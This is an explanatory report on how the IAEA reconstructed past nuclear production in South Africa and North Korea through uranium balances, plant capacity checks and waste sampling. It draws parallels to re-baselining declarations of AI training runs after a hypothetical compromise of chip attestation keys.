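# Reconstructing Past Nuclear Production, and What the Same Would Take for Past AI Training

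## Declarations, completeness and the need for a new baseline

A state that accepts international inspection of its nuclear programme starts by giving inspectors a list of the nuclear material it holds. Inspectors can visit the listed sites and measure what is there. In a completeness investigation, they check whether the list has gaps, and in particular whether the state left out material it made before they arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has carried out such investigations in South Africa, North Korea and Libya. Researchers have since proposed ways for states to declare and verify large-scale AI development. Such a system would need the same sort of investigation if its own checks turned out to have failed.

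### Eighteen months of doubtful signatures

Suppose two rival states agree to declare to each other every large AI training run, the long computation that turns data into a new model. Each run uses thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Each chip issues attestations, which are statements about what the chip is or what it has run, signed with a secret key stored in its hardware. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered it since. For two years the declarations and the attestations agree. Then a security researcher shows that, because of a weakness introduced by a software update 18 months ago, anyone with physical access to the chips could have extracted the signing key.

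The two states are the ones with physical access. An attestation forged with the real key looks exactly like an honest one, so rechecking the old signatures cannot reveal a forgery. Either state could have run a bigger job than it declared and forged attestations to match the smaller figure. It could also have trained another model on chips that were, according to their attestations, idle or serving customers' requests. Or neither state may have cheated, and every attestation may be genuine. The signatures are consistent with all of these histories, so a state that kept the agreement can no longer show that it did.

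The manufacturer can fix the vulnerability and issue new keys, and from that day inspectors can again rely on what the chips sign. The repair does not restore the evidence from the period in doubt, the time for which nobody can trust the earlier records any longer. If a chip signs an old log with a new key, the signature proves only that the log existed when it was signed. Training also produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which the owner can copy, hide and train further. A state that made an undeclared model in the fifth month still has it after the repair, and any later declaration that starts from the models already on the list will also omit it.

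The two states need a new baseline declaration, a statement of holdings and past activity that inspectors can check later changes against. In this report, re-baselining means making and checking such a declaration because the old one is no longer reliable.

No states have such an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that record such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They warn that many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and that on-chip security in particular poses unsolved problems. Several layers would help in the forged-key case, but a power meter would help investigators only if it was recording during the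 18 months, whereas they could still interview an engineer afterwards.

### Correctness and completeness

The IAEA's staff settled on the terms "correctness" and "completeness" in the early 1990s. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one participant recalls a discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then head of the Agency. The staff debated whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided to keep the two separate. A declaration is correct if what the state declared is really there, in the stated amount, and complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared.

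Correctness and completeness can fail independently. Suppose a state owns 50 kilograms of plutonium, 40 in one store and 10 in another. If it declares only the first store, and inspectors find 40 kilograms there, the declaration is correct but incomplete. If it declares both stores but the first turns out to hold only 32 kilograms, the declaration is complete but incorrect. Inspectors will discover the 8-kilogram shortfall by measuring the declared stores with good instruments, but those measurements will not lead them to an undeclared store.

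The distinction applies to AI with little change. A state that reports two of its three training runs, with accurate figures for both, has made a correct but incomplete declaration. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way, into checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check has two parts. Inspectors must account for all the work done in the data centres they know about, and must also satisfy themselves that nobody has a hidden one. The forged key damages the evidence on declared runs and known data centres. It makes little difference to the search for hidden data centres, because chips outside the system never sent attestations.

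Inspection cannot prove outright that a declaration is complete, because that would mean proving that nothing undeclared exists. The IAEA (2022) therefore offers "credible assurances" in its safeguards glossary and disclaims absolute ones. In practice, investigators estimate how much a state could have produced in the past, or how much its records and waste suggest it did produce, and compare the estimate with the declaration.

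### Safeguards agreements and the unmonitored past

The legal setting for this work is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which states without nuclear weapons must conclude with the IAEA if they join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Safeguards are the Agency's accounting and inspection measures. The model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, applies them to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control, solely to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The IAEA reads "all" to include material the state has failed to declare.

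The state must first send the Agency an initial report listing all its nuclear material under the agreement. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, so if the agreement takes effect on 5 March, the report is due by 30 April. The Agency builds an inventory from this report and updates it as later reports come in. Its inspectors check the initial report through ad hoc inspections, during which they may visit any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. This access works well for checking that the report is correct, but is less useful for checking that it is complete, because the state's own list largely determines where the inspectors go. If the Agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection at other places after consulting the state.

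A country with no nuclear history files a short initial report, and there is little to investigate. If a country ran enrichment plants or reactors for years before joining, its report gives the stock on one date, but that stock depends on everything the plants produced, consumed, spilled and threw away while nobody from outside was counting. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* lists seven states that signed safeguards agreements in the 1990s after running earlier programmes: Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, North Korea, South Africa and Ukraine. It also notes that the law does not oblige a state to give details of its past, so investigators depend on what the state chooses to open. Even a willing state may not know the answer. The United States found in 2009 that it held 2.4 tons less plutonium than its records implied. That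 would be enough for hundreds of weapons, but nobody can say whether all of it ever existed. The US estimate of plutonium lost to waste rose from 3.4 tons in 1996 to 12.7 tons in later work. British officials reported that their predecessors had destroyed many early records and that some surviving figures lacked units. A gap between the records and the stock is therefore weak evidence of concealment on its own.

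For its first decades, the safeguards system focused mainly on declared material. The IAEA has acknowledged that the weakness of this approach was exposed by the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and by later events in North Korea. The Agency began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The Agency now considers drawing its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only for states with both agreements in force.

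### Feed, tails and spent fuel

There are two materials from which states make nuclear weapons, and each comes out of a process that investigators can partly reconstruct.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a weapon. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant divides its uranium feed into a small product stream with more uranium-235 and a large stream of leftovers, the tails, with less. Product with 20 percent or more uranium-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU). The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so all the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the product, the tails, or the pipes and waste.

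This allows a simple calculation. Let a plant process 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 700 kilograms of uranium-235, into product at 90 percent and tails at 0.3 percent. With no other losses, the two balances are:

feed = product + tails

feed × 0.007 = product × 0.90 + tails × 0.003

Solving the equations gives about 446 kilograms of product, containing 401 kilograms of uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.35 percent instead, the same feed yields only about 390 kilograms of product, containing 351 kilograms of uranium-235. A difference of 0.05 percentage points in the tails therefore changes the uranium-235 estimate by 50 kilograms.

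The IAEA's "significant quantity" gives a scale for the 50 kilograms. It is the approximate amount of material at which the agency can no longer exclude the manufacture of a nuclear explosive, set at 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 8 kilograms for plutonium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the physical minimum for a chain reaction. By this measure, the uncertain tails in the example may conceal either enough HEU for two weapons or no HEU at all.

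Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and then turns into plutonium-239 through two radioactive decays. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive fission products, until reprocessing separates it chemically. A continuous run of reprocessing is called a campaign. An investigator has to establish how much plutonium the reactor made, which depends on its power and running time, and how much the operator then separated. The waste from a campaign is also evidence, because its mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and how long ago it came out.

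Plant operators and inspectors bring such figures together in a material balance. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles powders or liquids it is seldom zero, because every measurement has some error. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent of the material handled. A plant with a throughput of 800 kilograms could therefore be out by 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity, from measurement error alone. The 1 percent figure is for a working plant under normal conditions, and an investigator who reconstructs the early years of a closed plant will usually have to accept a larger error.

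### Chips, FLOP and checkpoints

In AI, the productive capacity lies in the chips. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Manufacturers quote a theoretical peak speed, but real workloads achieve only a fraction of it, called the utilization. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at full speed, but only 3.1 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent utilization and 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 30 percent. An investigator who knows the number of chips and the dates but must guess the utilization faces much the same difficulty as one who must guess the tails.

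Baker and colleagues propose a form of "compute accounting" that resembles a material balance. Sensors in a data centre would indicate roughly how much computing took place, and inspectors would check that the declared workloads add up to that total. The researchers list estimating achievable utilization as one of the unsolved problems.

A training run produces a set of weights, and developers save copies called checkpoints, each recording the state of the model at one moment in training. Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a checkpoint can be in any number of places at once, so deleting one copy does not prove that the others are gone. Computing also has no conserved substance like uranium-235. Enrichment leaves tonnes of tails that an inspector can sample decades later, but a finished computation leaves mainly records, and the people under investigation may be the ones who keep them.

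### A first baseline, a corrected one and a rebuilt one

How much an investigation must reconstruct depends on what inspectors knew before it began. South Africa and North Korea each needed a first baseline because no outside body had a verified account of their whole programmes, so inspectors had to reconstruct production from the day the first plant started. In South Africa, the Agency checked the uranium accounts against what the plants could have made. In North Korea, waste samples were inconsistent with the declaration. One advantage of a first baseline is that the stock started at zero.

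Libya disclosed a programme that it had left out of its existing declaration, and inspectors had to establish a corrected baseline. The new account was detailed, but it came from the same government that had given them the false one, so the records and testimony of Libya's foreign suppliers became an important check.

For years the Agency maintained continuity of knowledge in Iran, meaning an unbroken record of where material and equipment were, kept through seals, cameras or visits. Monitoring then lapsed, so the baseline needs rebuilding. Investigators can still start from the last verified inventory, and their main task is to account for what Iran made or moved after it.

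The forged-key case looks most like Iran's, since the last declarations from before the software update may still be sound. But inspectors know the day they lose a camera, while the two states in the example learned of their loss 18 months late and have only a technical argument that it began with the update. If the chips turn out to have had the weakness when they left the factory, there is no earlier verified inventory to start from. Investigators would then have to reconstruct the whole history of those chips, as for a first baseline.

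## South Africa: uranium accounts checked against plant capacity

South Africa's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and on 30 October the government sent the IAEA its initial report. The report listed several hundred kilograms of HEU, nearly all of it from one enrichment plant that had run for 15 years outside safeguards. Inspectors could weigh and sample the HEU they were shown, but to judge whether there had been more, they had to reconstruct what the plant had produced since the 1970s. VERTIC (2021), a research centre for treaty verification, considers this the only practical attempt to verify the output of an enrichment programme that had operated outside safeguards.

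The IAEA's member states had asked for the investigation in September 1991. In September 1992 the Agency reported that its team had found no evidence that South Africa's initial report was incomplete. In March 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built nuclear weapons from the HEU and then dismantled them, so the Agency's second report, in September 1993, covered both the uranium and the weapons.

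### One plant and fifteen years of records

The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), a state body, enriched the uranium at a site next to its Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. Its pilot plant, the Y Plant, used a South African process in which hydrogen carried uranium gas through fixed tubes. Each pass raised the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the plant linked many stages in a chain called a cascade.

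Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, describes the plant's history. Operators started the first stages at the end of 1974 and ran the whole cascade from March 1977. The cascade took months to settle, so the first HEU did not come out until January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen and stopped the plant. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more HEU until July 1981. For half of 1986 it made low-enriched uranium for test fuel for the Koeberg power station, and it closed on 1 February 1990. An investigator who assumed full output for all 15 years would calculate far more HEU than the plant made, and might mistake the difference for a hidden stock.

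The investigation therefore depended on day-to-day records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC first offered only the pilot plant's operating records, which the team said were not enough. The AEC then also provided the plant's accounting records and electricity consumption, the records of a second plant that made only low-enriched uranium, and the history of all nuclear material flows, including imports.

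Each type of record allowed a different check. The feed and product registers showed how much material entered and left the plant. Transfer records let the team compare the sending and receiving facilities' accounts of a batch. Logs of stage availability showed which parts of the cascade were running and when. Enrichment by this process uses a lot of electricity, so an unrecorded period of production should have shown up in the electricity figures. Those figures went back only to 1980, so they could not be used to check the plant's first HEU production, in 1978 and 1979.

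The agreement obliged South Africa to keep records for only five years. About two-thirds of the months in which the plant produced HEU were more than five years before September 1991, so if the AEC had kept only what the rule required, the team would have had no documents for most of the production it was trying to check. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s and, "fortunately", as the IAEA put it, nobody had destroyed them. In conversations recorded by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one inspector says that the South Africans luckily "hadn't followed the rules", though the rule sets only a minimum and allows records to be kept longer.

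The team had too many paper records to read in full during the first investigation, so it made random checks for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. Another inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that he and his colleagues recreated 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Outside laboratories dated samples of the ink and paper. The inspector himself never doubted the records, because he came to recognise the habits of individual operators. That is a personal impression, but a forger would also have had to make thousands of entries agree across feed, power, stage and transfer records.

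The import records were weaker. South Africa had bought uranium abroad while it was under heavy international pressure, and the AEC would not name the suppliers or show the team the shipping documents, so the team had to rely largely on the AEC's own records for the quantities imported. A purchase of low-enriched uranium that arrived in 1981 mattered particularly, because a plant that starts with low-enriched instead of natural uranium has less enriching to do and can make more HEU in the same time. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that the imported material had gone into the enrichment plants.

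### Does the uranium-235 balance close?

The team first checked the uranium-235 balance of each enrichment plant by comparing the feed with the total of product, tails and losses. In 1992 the two amounts did not match at either plant. The IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" at both without giving its size, and suggested that the AEC's accounting methods might be the cause.

The AEC gave the team its yearly figures for material unaccounted for, but the team decided not to use them. The AEC had calculated them mainly for financial audits and had concentrated on the valuable HEU. Plant managers had no suitable instruments for measuring the uranium inside the running equipment and were unwilling to interrupt production to drain it. A year's figure could therefore mean that uranium was missing, or only that more of it than usual was in the pipes on the day of the count. A balance over the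 plant's whole life avoids much of this problem, because uranium that stayed in the pipes one year came out in another.

The tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, remain a problem. The AEC had measured its enriched product by methods in line with the safeguards practice of the time. It had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the tails because, it explained, the plant's management considered them to be worth little. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Thomas Cochran (1994) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, calculated how much this mattered. He used figures that the AEC had made public and an estimate of the tails from other sources.

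The plant had produced about 370,643 kilograms of tails. Their average uranium-235 content, or assay, was 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. In kilograms of uranium-235 this gives:

content of the tails = 370,643 × 0.00456 ≈ 1,690

one standard deviation = 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 263

two standard deviations ≈ 526

The HEU contained much less uranium-235 than the tails, probably about 700 kilograms. In the balance, the HEU is the feed minus the tails, so an error of 263 kilograms in the tails causes an equal error in the HEU. Cochran put the result at 758 kilograms of uranium-235, plus or minus 526. That margin is 21 times the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU. By this calculation alone, South Africa could have made between 232 and 1,284 kilograms.

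The AEC had itself published the figure of 526 kilograms. Cochran worked backwards from it, assuming the tails assay was the only important source of error, and got about 367,000 kilograms of tails. This is so close to the 370,643 kilograms in the other estimate that errors in the feed and the enriched product can have contributed very little.

The assay was hard to establish even after the plant had closed. It had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years. The operators had filled each storage cylinder in several layers without mixing them, so a sample from one layer did not represent the whole cylinder. Cochran counts some 600 cylinders and Stumpf more than 270, so a proper measurement would have been a large job by either count.

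South Africa responded to press reports of the discrepancy that the 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual gap, which means the gap was less than 105 kilograms. Cochran guessed that it was more than 88, since otherwise the AEC would presumably have said "six times". The calculated amount of HEU was larger than the amount South Africa had declared, and the AEC said the missing uranium-235 was in the tails.

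That explanation is plausible, because the gap disappears if the average assay was about 0.48 percent instead of 0.456, a change of less than half a standard deviation. But the balance would have looked just as acceptable if South Africa had hidden the material. Cochran estimated that the gap was equivalent to about two weapons of the South African type, and a gap four times as large would still have been within the margin. Cochran also objected to the assumption that better measurements would favour South Africa, since a more accurate assay could also turn out lower, which would widen the gap.

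The team made four more visits after the 1992 report. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that consulting the AEC and re-examining individual periods of operation and shutdown had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The team now thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the HEU, low-enriched uranium and tails were consistent with the feed. It published no figure for the remaining gap, so it is unclear whether the 88 to 105 kilograms describes the gap before or after this work. The discrepancy at the second plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

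### Could the plant have made more?

Uranium accounts can balance even when they omit some production. If the operators had run the plant for a month on unrecorded uranium and also left the resulting HEU and tails out of the books, the recorded amounts would still balance, because the missing feed would equal the missing product and tails combined.

The team therefore also compared the declared HEU with the most the plant could have produced. The number of stages in a cascade limits how much separation it can do in a month. If the plant needed nearly all its working time to make the declared HEU, it could not have spent a month secretly making more. If it needed only half that time, the operators would have had to explain how they used the other half.

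The plant's design was a poor guide to its actual capacity, just as a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to the computing it has done. David Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, notes that operational problems kept the plant from making as much weapon-grade uranium as its designers had intended. To learn how it had performed, inspectors examined many thousands of operating and shutdown records. The AEC gave the IAEA copies of several thousand of these, along with some originals and technical reports from the plant's lifetime. The reports described effects on output, such as chemical losses, that were specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials.

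As with the balance, the team cautiously found it "reasonable to conclude" that the HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount in the initial report. The test was a strong addition because it used the hours each stage had run instead of the tails assay, so poorly measured cylinders could not affect it. But both tests depended on the AEC's operating records, and for the chemical losses the team had to rely on the AEC's knowledge of a process that no other country used. The IAEA published neither its capacity estimate nor the margin of error, so outsiders cannot judge how much undeclared HEU the test could have detected.

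Cochran attempted something similar from public information. He counted 115.5 months of HEU production in the roughly 181 months between the start-up of the plant's first stages and its closure. He then divided the plant's work between weapons uranium, fuel for the SAFARI-1 research reactor and test fuel for Koeberg. He estimated that the plant had made about 843 kilograms of HEU for weapons, expressed as 90 percent enriched uranium, with an uncertainty of 52 kilograms. The calculation starts from the mass and assay of the tails, so it cannot replace the IAEA's test. The 52 kilograms covers only the uncertainty in dividing the tails among the plant's products, and excludes the much larger uncertainty in the assay.

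### What the inspectors were told in 1992

On 4 September 1992 the IAEA reported that its team had found no evidence of missing material or facilities. The team had visited every location it had asked to see. The report does not mention a weapons programme.

Six months later, on 17 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the documents of that programme. They finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. It had built six complete devices and parts of a seventh. Two members of the IAEA team happened to be at the AEC that day, on a visit about the uranium accounts.

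The team had been to some of the programme's sites before. In 1992, acting on information it had received, it asked to visit Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. There it saw a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. South African officials said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear explosive tests there.

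Vastrap was South Africa's nuclear test site. Workers completed two deep shafts there in 1976 and 1977 and, according to Stumpf, built the shed over one of them when officials returned to inspect the shafts in 1987. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), Robert Kelley, an inspector on the 1993 team, writes that the building was passed off as a garage and that a stand for draining engine oil hid the top of the shaft. He dates this cover story to 1993, but the IAEA's report shows that inspectors had already seen the building in 1992. The concrete ramp in the report may well be the oil stand Kelley describes.

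The finding about Vastrap was accurate but incomplete. The samples contained no radioactive debris because South Africa had abandoned the site in 1977 without exploding anything. The team's search for traces of a test did not reveal the evidence of the programme, which was a hole under the floor.

At Pelindaba, the team also visited Building 5000, which was empty apart from some waste and old equipment. The AEC described it as a former "general purpose critical facility", a place for experiments that bring nuclear material to the point of a self-sustaining chain reaction. It said its Reactor Development Group had used the building and abandoned it in the early 1980s. Much of this was true, but Kelley explains that the group had designed the country's first weapons and that its engineers had used Building 5000 to check the calculations behind them.

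A third answer concerned an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay, on the south coast. The AEC mentioned the plan in 1992, and the team did not visit the site because nothing had been built there. In 1993 the team learned that the reactor would have been able to make plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a nuclear weapon.

In all three cases the inspectors could check the physical facts in the answer. There was a shed at Vastrap, Building 5000 had been out of use for years, and nobody had built a reactor at the coast. But the answers were misleading about what the places had been for, and neither samples nor uranium accounts could show their real purpose.

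### A sound account of the uranium and a false one of its purpose

By 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, South Africa had melted down all the HEU from its weapons, returned it to the AEC, and decontaminated the weapons factory, known as Circle. No uranium was missing from the accounts because of the weapons, since the HEU was in the AEC's store when the state drew up its initial report and none remained at Circle to declare.

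A material balance does not depend on how metal was used between two measurements. A kilogram of HEU produced in 1983 and in the store in 1991 counts as one kilogram of product and one kilogram of stock, whether it spent the years between on a shelf or in a bomb. An account of computing has the same limitation, because the total number of chip-hours is the same whatever the owner says the chips were working on.

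Stumpf maintains that South Africa had no duty to mention the weapons in 1991. He argues that the treaty applied only from the date of accession, and that the IAEA's instructions covered nuclear material and facilities, not programmes that had already ended. The government considered an announcement and decided against it. Even if he is right about the law, South Africa did more than stay silent, because it also used cover stories at Vastrap and Building 5000.

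The quantity of HEU was itself a clue to its purpose. Albright puts South Africa's stock in 1991 at just over 800 kilograms with an average enrichment of about 70 percent, so it contained roughly 570 kilograms of uranium-235. The obvious peaceful use was fuel for SAFARI-1. Cochran estimates that the reactor needed about 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235 a year at its power level at the time, and about 11 at full power. The stock would have lasted nearly 160 years at the lower rate and about 50 at the higher.

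The inspectors noticed the size of the HEU stock. One of them says in the PNNL conversations that it was too large for the reactor alone, and that the IAEA would have had to say so if South Africa had not admitted to its weapons programme. He was speaking with hindsight, and the 1992 report contains no such warning. The team recorded that the AEC had turned some of the HEU into metal and made reactor fuel from part of it, but gave no purpose for the rest. Its instructions were to verify the inventory, and a state is allowed to own more HEU than it needs.

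### Auditing the uranium from the weapons

After de Klerk's announcement, the team could examine the records of ARMSCOR, the state arms manufacturer that had run Circle. The team compared each transfer in those records with the AEC's accounts. The IAEA concluded that all the HEU the AEC had supplied for weapons had been returned, and that this material was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. Albright later reported that the weapons programme had received about 478 kilograms of HEU, of which about 385 were in the seven weapon cores at the end. About 88 kilograms had become scrap and been returned for recycling, and 6 were lost.

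Until then the team had been comparing the AEC's records with one another. ARMSCOR was a separate organisation with its own records. By comparing these with the AEC's, the team could have found that ARMSCOR had kept some of the HEU it was sent, or that it had received HEU that the AEC never entered as product.

The audit also provided history needed to interpret the uranium accounts. Cochran reports that the HEU in the first weapon was impure and only about 80 percent enriched, and that the AEC later removed it and put it through the enrichment plant again. Simply adding up the product register would count that HEU twice. An investigator who didn't know about the weapon would have struggled to explain why finished HEU was going back into the plant.

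The team then checked the weapons. Officials had destroyed most of the classified papers in March 1993, but ARMSCOR still had a logbook for each completed weapon. The inspectors matched identification numbers in the logbooks with the remaining parts and with handwritten lists from the dismantling. South Africa's disclosure also let them compare the number of weapons it admitted to with the HEU that the plant had made, and they found the two consistent.

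Nobody had kept records of the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built for a possible underground test. Neither the AEC nor ARMSCOR had recorded the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal with little nuclear or financial value. The team could say only that it had no indication that substantial amounts were missing. This disregard for depleted uranium had also spoiled the measurements of the tails.

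In the summary of the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen instead says the HEU figures came to agree because previously unreported HEU from the weapons was added. The 1993 report does not support this. It compares the plant's capacity with the amounts in the initial report of 1991, and by then the HEU from the weapons was already back in the AEC's store.

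The 1993 report also praises South Africa for giving access to every facility the team asked to see. Kelley, however, recalls that South Africa had agreed to the visits on condition that the inspectors did not ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. At Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, a promotional film showed machinery that could also have made parts for gas centrifuges, another type of enrichment equipment. The team asked to see the workshop, but the South Africans refused, saying that centrifuges were outside the scope of the visit. Kelley thinks that the IAEA should have insisted. The AEC had told the team in 1992 that it had abandoned its centrifuge programme, and inspectors had seen rotors and test stands at Pelindaba, but they could not check the Somchem workshop.

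### Waste drums, later estimates and the conclusion of 2010

Measurements continued after the verdict of September 1993. Thousands of drums on a hill at Pelindaba held filters, scrap and other waste containing uranium of various enrichments. The team had wanted at least a rough estimate of their contents for the material balance. One inspector says in the PNNL conversations that a proper random sample would have meant reaching the last drum in the last row, and that there were cobras and pythons among the drums. According to Albright, the IAEA and South Africa took years to finish measuring the small quantities of HEU in this waste.

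Such work increased the declared stock. South Africa stated in 1991 that the pilot plant had produced and used about 921 kilograms of HEU. Albright's later total is 993 kilograms. Most of the difference is HEU that the AEC recovered, identified or measured after the plant closed, in scrap, filters and cold traps, for example. If this material had the 42 percent enrichment that Albright gives for the category, it contained about 30 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. His total excludes further additions from the drums after about 1995, which he believes were small. The initial report was therefore technically incomplete, although nothing suggests that South Africa left out this material on purpose.

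| Estimate | HEU (kg) | Uranium-235 in it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran: made for weapons, calculated from the tails | 843 ± 52, as 90 percent HEU | 758 ± 47 |
| Cochran: the same, less the discrepancy | 735 ± 53, as 90 percent HEU | 662 ± 49 |
| South Africa's statement of 1991, as given by Albright | 921 | no figure |
| Albright: total production | 993, average 68 percent | 677 |

The enrichments differ, so the last column is a better basis for comparison than the totals in kilograms of HEU. Cochran's figures leave out about 36 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU for SAFARI-1. Adding it brings his estimate of the plant's output to 794 kilograms when calculated from the tails, or 698 after subtracting the discrepancy. Albright's 677 is much closer to the second figure. This fits the AEC's claim that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails but does not prove it, because Albright's breakdown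 appears to be based on South Africa's own accounts of what left the plant.

Albright's figures do explain another discrepancy. Cochran had calculated that South Africa had enough HEU for 12 weapons, but it admitted to only six and an unfinished seventh. He suspected that the surplus was less enriched than the weapon designers wanted. In Albright's breakdown, less than half of the HEU went to the weapons programme. Much of the rest was enriched to about 45 percent or less, and the AEC had blended almost 170 kilograms of HEU into fuel for power reactors. Cochran had not deducted the blended HEU, so his estimate of South Africa's remaining HEU in 1991 was too high.

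South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, and in 2004 the IAEA sent a special mission back to the main sites of the weapons programme. Kelley writes that the mission inspected equipment, interviewed staff and saw no nuclear activity at the sites that could have supported a new programme. In its safeguards statement for 2010, 19 years after the initial report, the IAEA first included South Africa in its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in a state is in peaceful use. The IAEA draws this conclusion each year if it finds no sign that a state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. The conclusion relates to the state's present holdings, so it did not resolve the uncertainty about how much the pilot plant had made in the 1970s and 1980s.

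By then the IAEA had lost most of its own files on the 1993 visits. The Director General had kept them from member states, so nobody else had a copy. Kelley says that in 2004 officials could find almost none of the detailed notes and photographs. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

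## North Korea: waste samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea gave inspectors few operating records, unlike South Africa, which gave them thousands, so the IAEA had to rely mainly on what it could measure. Its inspectors sampled plutonium and radioactive waste at one plant, and within about two months of the first inspection the results had begun to conflict with North Korea's account. The IAEA has still not established how much plutonium the country had separated by 1992.

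### One campaign in 1990

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May. Until then, the agency had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a critical assembly (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The report also listed a working reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, two larger reactors under construction, a fuel factory and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant.

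The working reactor had started up in 1986. It produced about 25 megawatts of heat and held some 50 tonnes of natural uranium fuel in about 8,000 short rods. North Korea called it a power station, but Britain and France had developed reactors of this type to make both electricity and plutonium for weapons.

North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel from this reactor only once, in 1990, using rods damaged in operation. Officials also told Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, that their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from research reactor fuel in the 1970s. They said they had then built the large plant without first building a pilot plant.

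Accounts differ on how much plutonium the 1990 campaign yielded. Officials spoke of about 100 grams when Blix visited in May 1992. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that North Korea declared about 90 grams recovered and 40 grams lost. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* gives 84 grams, citing a 2000 book by Albright and Kevin O'Neill. Neither the 90-gram nor the 84-gram figure is first-hand, and the IAEA's public account mentions only "a small quantity". The 90-gram figure was published closer to the events, but the difference hardly matters, since both are about 1 percent of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

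### Plutonium and waste from different fuel

Inspectors sampled the plutonium, several kinds of waste, and the insides of the glove boxes (sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium). The plant had no proper means of sampling its most radioactive waste, so the operators improvised, and officials said some of them received excessive radiation doses. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and other laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples.

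The first contradiction came from the plutonium's isotopes. While fuel is in a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises with the fuel's exposure. Reprocessing separates chemical elements but leaves the mix of isotopes within each element almost unchanged, and a little plutonium stays in the waste. The separated plutonium and the plutonium left in the waste should therefore have the same share of plutonium-240 if they come from the same campaign. In North Korea the share was about 2.4 percent in the separated plutonium and about 2.25 percent in the waste.

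The difference is small, but it implied that the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from different fuel. The extraction that left this waste must also have produced plutonium that was not in the declaration. Extracting the declared plutonium must have left other waste, which the inspectors had not seen. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that did not match, and said there should be two more.

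The Agency also calculated that the fuel had been used for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea had declared. Both increase the amount of plutonium in the fuel, so this too pointed to a larger amount.

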